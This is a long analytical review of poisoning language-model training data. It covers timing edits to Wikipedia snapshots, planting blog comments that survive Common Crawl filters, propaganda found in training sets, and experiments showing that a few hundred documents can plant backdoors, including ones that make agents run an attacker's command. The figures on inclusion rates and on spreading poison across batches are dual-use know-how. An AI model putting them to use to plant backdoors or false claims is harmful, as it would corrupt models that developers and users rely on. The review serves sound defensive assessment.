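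The 6.5 percent figure is the success rate for an attacker who makes one attempt on every article, not the share of Wikipedia that one person could rewrite. English Wikipedia had more than six million articles, so getting planted edits into 6.5 percent of the articles in a snapshot would take millions of attempts within a day. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on rapid editing and bans on accounts would probably prevent this.

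The figure is more useful as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, about one in 15. An attacker who tried ten related articles would have a 49 percent chance of getting at least one edit into the snapshot, if the attempts were independent and nobody blocked the account. The true chance could be higher, because the estimate assumes the worst timing for the attacker and no second attempt after a reversion. The chance is also higher than average for articles that few people watch. But the researchers chose the best lead time after seeing the data, and a real attacker could only approximate it from earlier snapshots.

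Many smaller editions of Wikipedia were more vulnerable than the English one. Of the 35 other languages the researchers analysed, 22 had a higher success rate. The median was 8.2 percent and the highest 25.3 percent. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages with less other text, so a planted edit may have more influence there.

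Frontrunning mainly helps an attacker whose edit is too blatant to last. An attacker doesn't need to time a false claim that nobody notices, because if it stays in an obscure article for two years, every snapshot from that period will contain it.

### The reverted edit and the frozen snapshot

On the live site, undoing an edit protects everyone who opens the article afterwards. A chatbot with live search may use a stored copy for some days, as Liu and colleagues found in tests with deleted posts, but it will eventually fetch the corrected page. Nobody goes back to correct a snapshot, so snapshots "turn temporary vandalism into a permanent part of the record", according to Carlini's slides.

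Olmo 3's Wikipedia text was more than two and a half years old when its developers described the model, so a false sentence that stood for only ten minutes could have entered the model long after editors removed it. Frontrunning is unusual because it costs almost nothing but could have such a long-lasting effect.

But the next snapshot will contain the corrected article, so the attacker also has to get the edit into the snapshot that the developer uses. Suppose a developer is equally likely to choose any of a year's 24 snapshots, and the attacker makes one attempt before one of them. The chance that the edit reaches the developer is 6.5 percent divided by 24, or about 0.3 percent. Trying before every snapshot would raise the odds but leave a conspicuous pattern in the article's public history, and editors could then lock the article or block the account.

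### How much of this still applies

Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of training data than it used to. Carlini and colleagues note that it supplied more than 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but only 1.5 percent of the Pile, a public dataset from 2020. English Wikipedia now has roughly five billion words, or about 6.7 billion tokens. If a developer used each article once, Wikipedia would make up just over 0.1 percent of a training run the size of Olmo 3's. Even if an attacker replaced all the text in 6.5 percent of the articles, the planted text would be less than 0.01 percent of the training data.

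These percentages may understate Wikipedia's influence on a particular claim. If the subject is obscure, its Wikipedia article could be a large part of the training text about it. Quality filters are also likely to favour Wikipedia, and a developer may include it more than once in the training data. However, other websites copy Wikipedia, and most of their copies will contain the correct version.

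Dataset maintainers have fixed part of the split-view problem. By the time the paper appeared at a security conference in 2024, six of the ten datasets had published hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a downloader detect a changed picture. The most popular download program can check pictures against these hashes, but the check is optional, and some users skip it because it also rejects pictures changed for harmless reasons. Three similar datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.

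The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that they were missing from every large dataset released in the previous decade. This defends the research well, but the reviewers' point still matters to an assessor, because a developer's exposure depends on when it downloaded the data and whether it checked the hashes. An assessor can't learn either from the dataset's name.

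In January 2026, Wikimedia decided to cut its snapshots from two a month to one, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. This halves an attacker's opportunities each year but doesn't make any single attempt harder. Wikimedia also introduced a new export system to replace many of the older files, but the older system will still produce its file of current articles, which is a natural choice for training because it leaves out discussion pages and past versions.

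The new system may make the 2022 timing method obsolete. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes a database table that holds the current version of every page and feeds the new exports. Wikimedia updates the table once a day, so an attacker might no longer be able to predict a separate copying time for each article. But if many articles entered the table at one predictable moment, timing an edit could become easier. Neither tracker entry mentions the two remedies Carlini and colleagues proposed, a random copying order and a delay that would give editors time to undo vandalism. The 6.5 percent estimate describes the 2022 system, so the new exports need fresh measurements.

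A developer may also get Wikipedia through a separate service, linked from the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page, that supplies regularly updated copies of articles as readers see them. An assessor therefore needs to ask whether the training data included Wikipedia, which version the developer used, and when it was copied.

Common Crawl is a much larger source than Wikipedia for most language models, and it has no editors who review changes to the pages it collects. Carlini and colleagues point out that web pages also change constantly for legitimate reasons, so a large change isn't necessarily suspicious. Someone who owns a page can leave planted text there indefinitely and doesn't have to time an edit so that a snapshot captures it before anyone reverts it. The difficulty is getting Common Crawl to collect the page and the model developer to keep it in the training data.

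## Estimating how much planted text reaches the training set

An outsider without a well-known website can still write on other people's, for example in the comments under a blog post. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a model's training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, calculates an inclusion probability, which is the chance that a planted text reaches the final training set:

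*inclusion probability = chance that a page accepts outside text × chance that the crawl captures the text × chance that the text passes the filters*

Each chance counts only the text that got through the step before, which is why they can be multiplied.

### Working through the estimate for comments

The researchers took their pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release. They simulated the attack because posting on real sites could have harmed the sites and their users. They searched 181,857 pages, found comments on 3.4 percent of them, and replaced those comments with short questions and answers of their own. They then ran the pages through Olmo 3's text extraction program and filters.

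| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1 million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together pass 5.5 percent of the captured comments. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent without explaining the difference, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

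Most of the planted comments fail the filters because of the page around them. The filters assess each page as a whole, and 7.2 percent of the comments already there passed, only slightly more than the planted ones. The researchers also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite false and defamatory comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this didn't significantly increase the share that passed.

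If wording makes little difference, an attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages well than by rewording the text. The English-language filters reject about 60 percent of the pages that reach them, and an attacker can avoid most of that loss by commenting only on English pages. The 0.13 percent figure applies to an attacker who picks pages at random, and Graf and colleagues didn't test a more selective one.

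They argue that 0.13 percent is a lot by comparing it with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. This comparison makes the attack look stronger than it is. Reaching 0.13 percent would mean commenting on every page that has comments, and even matching Wikipedia's share would take about half of those pages. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) puts that month's release at 2.16 billion pages, so about 73 million of them would have comments. The planted comments average about 50 tokens, while the Wikipedia documents in Olmo 3's pool average about 550. Even if the two percentages are comparable, Wikipedia would contribute more than five times as many tokens as the planted comments.

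### How many comments an attacker would need

The number of pages an attacker has to try is the number of texts they want in the training set divided by the inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 texts, because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower probability and give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting software.

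Most of those attempts would take almost no effort, because a program can skip the 96.6 percent of pages that have no comments. The attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments, which is a small job for a spammer.

The weak point of this estimate is its target of 250 documents. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of the planted comments. They were also meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, whereas the comments make ordinary claims. Souly and colleagues built all their documents the same way, with hundreds of tokens of gibberish in each, so their experiments can't show whether 250 short comments would have any effect.

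One way to allow for the difference in length is to count tokens. The 250 documents contained 420,000 poisoned tokens, and 8,400 comments would supply as many. The table adds a stricter target of 0.001 percent of Olmo 3's training tokens, the lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues used when they trained models on planted opinions. The second and third rows are calculated from the published averages and don't appear in either paper.

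| Target | Comments in the training set | Comments posted | Pages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| 420,000 tokens | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6.2 million |
| 0.001% of Olmo 3's tokens | 1.2 million | 30 million | 880 million |

The strictest target would require the attacker to post comments on about two fifths of the pages with comments in the December crawl. So the attack could be easy or close to impossible, depending on which target is right for the attacker's goal.

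Writing longer comments would reduce the number needed, but comments of 1,680 tokens would each need different wording, and a site's moderators would be more likely to notice them. Ettinger and colleagues removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from Olmo 3's web data, keeping at least one copy of each. A 37-word comment is less than half that length, so it could appear on thousands of pages without being removed by this step.

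### What the estimate leaves out

A page can have comments without letting strangers add one. In a larger sample from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with commenting software, of which 84,429 accepted comments without an account. The sample came from 100 of the crawl's 100,000 files, or about 2.2 million pages if those files were of average size. On that assumption, about 3.9 percent of all pages in the sample accepted such comments, close to the 3.4 percent in the estimate.

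An open comment form doesn't guarantee that a comment will appear. The researchers posted automatically to their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform in their sample, with settings that allowed anonymous comments. Many real sites hold comments for approval or block automated posting, so the researchers acknowledge that they may have overestimated the number of vulnerable pages.

HALFLIFE also has no factor for timing. It starts with pages that Common Crawl has already collected, while a real attacker needs the crawler to return after the comment is posted and before anyone deletes it. About 64 percent of the addresses in the December crawl had appeared in earlier ones, so old crawls are a useful guide to where the crawler goes, but not to how likely it is to return to a particular page in time.

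Olmo 3's records provide a partial check on the filtering figures. Its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, and rule-based and language filters cut these to 38.8 billion, or 15 percent. The equivalent filters in the simulation passed about 12 percent. Deduplication then cut Olmo 3's documents to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion of those contributed to the final training mix.

Deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that reached it in Olmo 3's pipeline, but it made no difference in the simulation. This is probably because Olmo 3's developers combined 104 crawls, which contained many captures of the same pages, while the simulation used a sample from one. The effect on a planted comment is hard to predict, because the developers kept the most recent of any near-identical documents. That could be the version with the new comment, or a later one from after a moderator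 had removed it.

Another developer's filters could change the result much more. In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues ran text from a data-poisoning service through the filters used to build three public training datasets. DCLM-baseline's filters let through 0.1 percent of it, FineWeb's 13.0 percent and C4's 50.8 percent. A rate measured on Olmo 3's filters could be far too high or too low for a commercial model whose developer keeps its filters secret.

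Small changes in format can matter as much as the choice of filters. Zhang and colleagues also tested crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They rebuilt one and filled its pages with meaningless text. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9 percent of the pages when paragraphs ended with a full stop or similar mark, and 16.4 percent when they didn't. The effect was larger than the one Graf and colleagues got from rewording comments, probably because the tarpit's operator controls the whole page.

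Zhang and colleagues also used one of the tarpits for a test against a finished dataset, FineWeb. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from the tarpit's maze in crawls that fed FineWeb. The researchers searched the FineWeb data from two of those crawls, which held 36 of the pages, and found one. That matched the expected number, since their copy of FineWeb's filters had passed 3.0 percent of archived pages from the same maze. A single page isn't much evidence, but it supports the basic method of running sample pages through a public pipeline to estimate how many will get in.

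### Why advertisements fail

Automated auctions let anyone buy advertising space on many websites without posting comments or dealing with each owner. However, Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders.

The slots are empty because a page normally loads its advertisements by running a script in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and doesn't run the script, so it never receives the advertisement.

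Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9 percent of them held a frame from another website, and browser security rules keep the frame's contents separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent contained text within the page, but none of it came from an advertiser. About two thirds of these slots showed topic suggestions generated by Google, and the rest showed stray pieces of code.

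This rules out automated advertising but not all paid placement. The researchers excluded sponsored articles and other material that a publisher adds to its own pages. A crawler can read a sponsored article as easily as any other, but the attacker has to find a publisher willing to run it.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether this would remove planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had already passed all the filters and added four kinds of poison, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

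| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | The repeated wording | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

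Paraphrasing removes strings that don't belong in normal prose, so it could be a good defence against backdoors with an artificial trigger. With only 1.2 percent of gibberish comments surviving paraphrasing, an attacker would have to try more than 15 million pages to get 250 of them into the training set. But paraphrasing usually keeps the claims in fluent sentences, so it would lower a false claim's probability of inclusion only from 0.13 percent to about 0.09 percent.

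The researchers checked the rewritten text but didn't train models on it, so the effect of the surviving claims on a model is unknown. Rewriting could weaken that effect, since only 34.3 percent of the pages kept both the claim and its question-and-answer format. It could also strengthen the effect by giving the claims the tone of an encyclopedia.

### Looking for real propaganda

While HALFLIFE estimates what planted text could get into the training set, *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) looked for propaganda that was already there. The study came from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for material from known influence operations, then tested whether a model had memorised any of it.

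DFRLab ran the memorisation test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that hasn't been through post-training. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article to see whether it would produce the rest.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| English site of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Untestable, because most of it postdates the model's data |
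| Article by the Russian state outlet RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost the whole article, nearly word for word |
| Site from Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing found |
| News sites from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages with no article text | Nothing found |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with readable text | At least one release, almost word for word |

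The Glassbridge finding is well supported, although DFRLab checked only a few of the archived pages. The news sites load their articles with a script, so Common Crawl saved empty pages. It misses advertisements for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with one of the poisoning sites they tracked. Glassbridge's press releases, however, were part of the page itself, and the model could reproduce one about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War.

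Pravda's presence in the archive has also clearly grown. The network publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them. Even so, 40,000 articles are only about 0.002 percent of a two-billion-page crawl. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had only just begun to collect the site in quantity, so even that recent model could have learned little from it.

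DFRLab's evidence doesn't justify its further prediction that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Olmo 3's developers used only about 1.2 percent of the web documents they started with, and at that rate about 500 of the 40,000 articles would remain. English news articles may pass filters much more often than the average document, but DFRLab didn't run the articles through any filters. It also didn't measure how much other text covers the same subjects.

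### What a memorisation test can prove

The RT result is strong evidence that Llama's training data included the article, because a model is very unlikely to guess a long text word for word. It also suggests that the article appeared many times. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested two models whose training data is public. The models reproduced a passage in about 1 percent of attempts if it occurred once in the data, and in 45 to 49 percent if it occurred at least ten times. The second group contained only 26 passages, but the difference is large.

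DFRLab attributes the memorisation to the 17 captures in Common Crawl. That is plausible if Meta left the duplicates in, but DFRLab notes that Meta removes duplicates before training. Copies of the article on other websites could also explain the result, so the test shows that the text reached the training set but not how it got there.

Other models might not have memorised the article so well. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models memorised some books about ten times more heavily than the researchers had expected in the worst case. DFRLab's results also include no completions of ordinary news articles from 2023 for comparison, so they don't show whether Llama memorised RT unusually well.

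A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If models reproduce text only about 1 percent of the time after seeing it once, they will usually fail even when the text was in their training data. DFRLab doesn't report how many Doppelgänger articles it tried. The test therefore doesn't support its conclusion that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs". DFRLab is right that text in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily reach the training set, but the evidence from filtering supports this better than the failed completions do.

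DFRLab's broadest claim is that training data "has already been compromised". This is true in the sense that Llama's data contained propaganda, as almost any large collection of web text will. But RT published the article for human readers, and the audit contains no evidence that anyone planted it to influence a model. Llama recited the article when given its opening sentence, but DFRLab didn't test whether it would repeat the article's claims when a user asked a question.

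### Searching finished datasets

An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by searching a dataset after its developers have filtered it, but the search has to identify the right material. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, counted nearly 2 million documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl for 2024 alone, far more than DFRLab's total. But his count begins in 2013, and DFRLab dates the growth of the network's English site to 2023. About a third of his documents were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have long-established newspapers with Pravda in their names.

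Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia, and found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality portion and two per million in its low-quality portion. He interprets this as propaganda getting past quality filters, but a quality filter would also favour genuine newspapers, and by his analysis only about 2.7 percent of the documents he collected from Common Crawl were hardcore propaganda.

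Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, matched text instead of website names. They compared 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or had distributed through an official study app. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. According to the project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched.

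That is about 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The threshold for a match was fairly low, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the documents may only quote official text. A government that directs a country's news outlets also has far more reach than an outsider posting comments. The share of matching documents varied widely by subject, and was as high as 24 percent among those that mention the Communist Party's plenums, its periodic leadership meetings.

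## How many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour

Whether an attack succeeds depends on both how much planted text gets through the filters and how much the attack needs. Researchers long assumed that an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the training data, because clean text dilutes the poisoned text. The alternative assumption is that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, however much clean text there is.

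### What each assumption implies as datasets grow

Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned up to 0.1 percent of the training data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, and one common rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

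Larger models are usually trained on more data, so they are safer if an attacker must poison a fixed share of it, because the attacker's work grows with the dataset. They are more exposed if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, since the attacker needs no more documents and has more places to plant them. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents in a larger dataset.

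The two assumptions give very different answers for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the size of Olmo 3's:

| What the attacker needs | Poisoned tokens | Documents of 1,680 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the corpus | 15 billion | 8.9 million |
| 0.00016% of the corpus | 24 million | 14,000 |
| 250 documents | 420,000 | 250 |

The first row requires more than 35,000 times as much text as the last. The middle row uses the smallest share that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents were enough. Their largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, and nobody has tested whether 250 documents would be enough in a corpus of 15 trillion, which is 58 times larger.

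### The gibberish experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

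The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could test for it during pretraining. They couldn't do that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model without safety training complies with them anyway.

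They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token. A model that chooses among ten equally likely tokens at every step has a perplexity of 10. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

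All the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents passed this threshold easily, and none trained with 100 did so reliably. The table shows the results for 250 documents and the usual amount of training text. The last two columns are approximate, based on Anthropic's published charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen before the effect appeared | Increase in perplexity late in training |
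|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The smallest model was the least affected, even though its poisoned share was about 22 times that of the largest, so the share did not determine success. With 500 documents, the four sizes behaved almost identically. The effect appeared after each model had trained on about 100 to 125 of them, and perplexity ended about 355 to 460 higher with the trigger than without it.

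The minimum for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents. The researchers tested no number in between, so fewer than 250 may also be enough.

In the main comparison, the larger models also had more training text, so their greater ability to learn from each example may have offset some of the dilution. Extra runs with the two smaller sizes help separate these factors because they changed the amount of text while keeping the model the same. The effect appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time, but these runs covered only a fourfold range of data, and developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

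### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues also tested whether the finding held for another behaviour. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They resumed training from the halfway copy and added samples in which the text switched from English to German after a trigger.

They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent over 300 training steps. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, and the amount of clean text between them made little difference. Without the trigger, the model kept writing in English.

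In another test, the researchers took copies of Pythia from three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. The researchers then trained each copy on batches containing only poisoned samples. The attack reached a high success rate in all three copies after four such batches, even though the last copy had already seen about four times as much clean text as the first.

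The researchers also fitted a formula to the Pythia results:

*attack success rate ≈ 0.0047^(0.37^β)*

If β is the number of fully poisoned batches, which is consistent with the other results, the formula gives a success rate of 14 percent after one batch, 48 percent after two and 90 percent after four. It does not include the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one summarises their experiment but is a poor basis for predicting results on much larger datasets.

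### Packing the poison together

Each Pythia batch held 1,024 samples, so four fully poisoned batches contained about 4,100 poisoned samples. That is far more than 250, partly because concentrating poisoned samples in a few batches is inefficient.

After each batch, the training program averages the changes calculated from all the examples and adjusts the model's weights once, which is called a gradient step. A hundred poisoned samples therefore contribute to only one step if they are all in the same batch, but to a hundred steps if they are spread one per batch.

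Souly and colleagues tested batches that were 10, 25 or 50 percent poison and placed them at every training step, every second step or every fifth step. The more they concentrated the poison, the more poisoned samples the attack needed. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but leave this hypothesis for others to test.

An outsider's documents would probably be well spread out without any effort by the outsider. If 250 documents landed at random among Pythia's 143,000 training batches, there would be about an 80 percent chance that no two shared a batch.

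### What further clean training does

More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps after the backdoor's success rate had reached nearly 100 percent. How fast the rate then fell depended on how they had arranged the poison. One version weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three arrangements, they drew no conclusion about which lasts longest.

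Training on clean data also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, some strings that resembled the trigger could set it off, but this soon became rarer. A backdoor planted early in training may therefore be weaker by the end but harder to discover by accident.

At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps cover about 3.6 billion tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining stage was 28 times longer, so a real developer's last stage of pretraining could weaken a backdoor much more if it contained no new poison. Post-training might weaken it further, but testing that would need separate experiments.

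### Why so few examples might be enough

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation based on a network with a single artificial neuron, which sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger to some examples from one class and labels them as the other. With fewer poisoned examples, the attacker needs a stronger and therefore more conspicuous trigger.

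How much stronger depends on how the network learns. If π is the poisoned fraction, the required trigger strength is proportional to:

- *π^(−1/2)* if the network can only give new weights to features it already has
- *π^(−1/4)* if it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger

If the attacker's share of the training data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in a network that doesn't learn new features, but only ten times stronger in one that does. Modern networks do learn new features, so estimates that assume otherwise could make backdoors look harder to plant than they are.

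This theory is consistent with the gibberish experiment but doesn't predict a constant number of documents. If the number stays fixed while the dataset grows, the poisoned fraction shrinks and the theory requires a slowly strengthening trigger, about 2.2 times as strong for the largest model in the gibberish experiment as for the smallest. It's unclear what "strength" means for a string of characters. Seddik and Seddik tested their predictions on artificial data and small image datasets and didn't train any language models.

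### Does the number hold for harmful behaviour?

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training. The German experiment goes partway towards testing harder behaviours, because the model has to write fluently in another language, but that behaviour is still harmless and easy to recognise.

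*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour than producing gibberish. The researchers built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer, and poisoned the pretraining data to make the agents run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared in their input. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both this study and the gibberish experiment.

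The tests of small amounts of poison used a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, with a rare string as the trigger. The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if any attempt contained the command.

| Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
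| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The 2,500 documents had almost no effect, even though they contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably worked in the gibberish experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training. Each row also comes from a single training run, which may be why the smallest amount of poison worked better than the middle one.

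These results don't settle whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. But they show that 250 isn't a universal number. The low-rate tests may also understate the danger, because they used the weaker of the two kinds of trigger that Hu and colleagues studied. When 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the stronger kind succeeded on more than 90 percent of prompts.

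Fine-tuning experiments, which add poison after pretraining, also suggest that the number needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs in which the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 produced a reliable backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples of the same task sometimes turned a failed backdoor into a reliable one, because the contrast helped the model learn which feature was the trigger.

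### Other objections to the 250-document result

The largest model in the gibberish experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and Anthropic accepts that nobody knows how far the pattern continues as models grow. An outside paper, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

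Another objection is that the models in the main experiment had no post-training. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore haven't demonstrated a complete attack. They found that a small amount of targeted fine-tuning could nearly eliminate the German backdoor.

The experiment also assumes that all the poisoned documents reach the training set. To support this, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, or, by their calculation, about 0.27 percent of a typical training dataset. But 6.5 percent is the chance that a single edit succeeds, not the share of Wikipedia that one attacker could alter.

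Anthropic's better reply is that the attacker's main problem was always getting text into the dataset. Someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. Anthropic therefore expects the finding to help defenders more than attackers, especially since a developer can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poisoned text.

This reply holds only if one long page works as well as many short ones, which the experiments didn't test. The results on packing suggest it might not if pieces of the page end up in the same batch. An attacker who relies on blog comments also has little room to lengthen them, so the number of documents still matters a great deal to that attacker.

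### Making a model worse in general

An attacker might instead want to lower a model's overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied how this damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. The models had about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 9 to 40 billion tokens. The poison was chat exchanges in which gibberish or French followed a trigger.

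They paired each poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length, then compared their perplexity on ordinary text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

*damage ≈ C × ε^a*

Damage is the relative increase in perplexity, so 0.05 means perplexity rose by 5 percent. ε is the poison rate and C is a constant. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the attacker uses less poison. Halving the poison rate halves the damage if *a* is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if *a* is 2.

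Halder and colleagues found no single exponent that applied to every model. The exponent started near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones. Its values were generally not whole numbers, which is surprising because a simple argument implies an exponent of exactly 2.

The argument starts with a model whose weights are the best possible for clean text. Any small change makes the model worse, so these weights sit at the bottom of a valley in the graph of its errors. A small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the height increases with the square of the distance:

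*extra error ≈ ½ × k × (s × ε)²*

Here *s* is how far the weights move for a given amount of poison, and *k* is how steeply the valley curves. Doubling the poison doubles how far the weights move and quadruples the damage.

Halder and colleagues explain the other exponents by pointing out that training stops before a model has learned everything in its data. Some patterns are so hard that they would take much longer to learn. Longer training captures more of them, but it also gives the poison more influence.

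Suppose that after training time *T*, the clean patterns still to be learned have shrunk in proportion to *T^(−β)*, while the poison's influence has grown in proportion to *ε × T^γ*. The exponent then follows in three steps:

1. The two effects are equal when *T^(−β) = ε × T^γ*.
2. Solving for the training time gives *T = ε^(−1/(β+γ))*.
3. The damage depends on the square of these effects, so it is proportional to *ε^(2β/(β+γ))*.

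If β is three times γ, the exponent is 1.5. If the model learns the remaining patterns very quickly, β is large and the exponent approaches 2, as in the simple argument.

The amount of clean data also matters. In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, a single poisoned example could ruin a feature that appeared in only a few clean examples. When every feature had plenty of clean examples, the clean data diluted the poison. In one case, cutting the poison by a factor of 100 reduced the damage by a factor of 10 when clean examples were scarce and by a factor of 100 when they were plentiful.

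The link between this theory and real language models is still a hypothesis. The experiments also used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies, so the power law may not hold for the tiny amounts of poison an outsider could plant.

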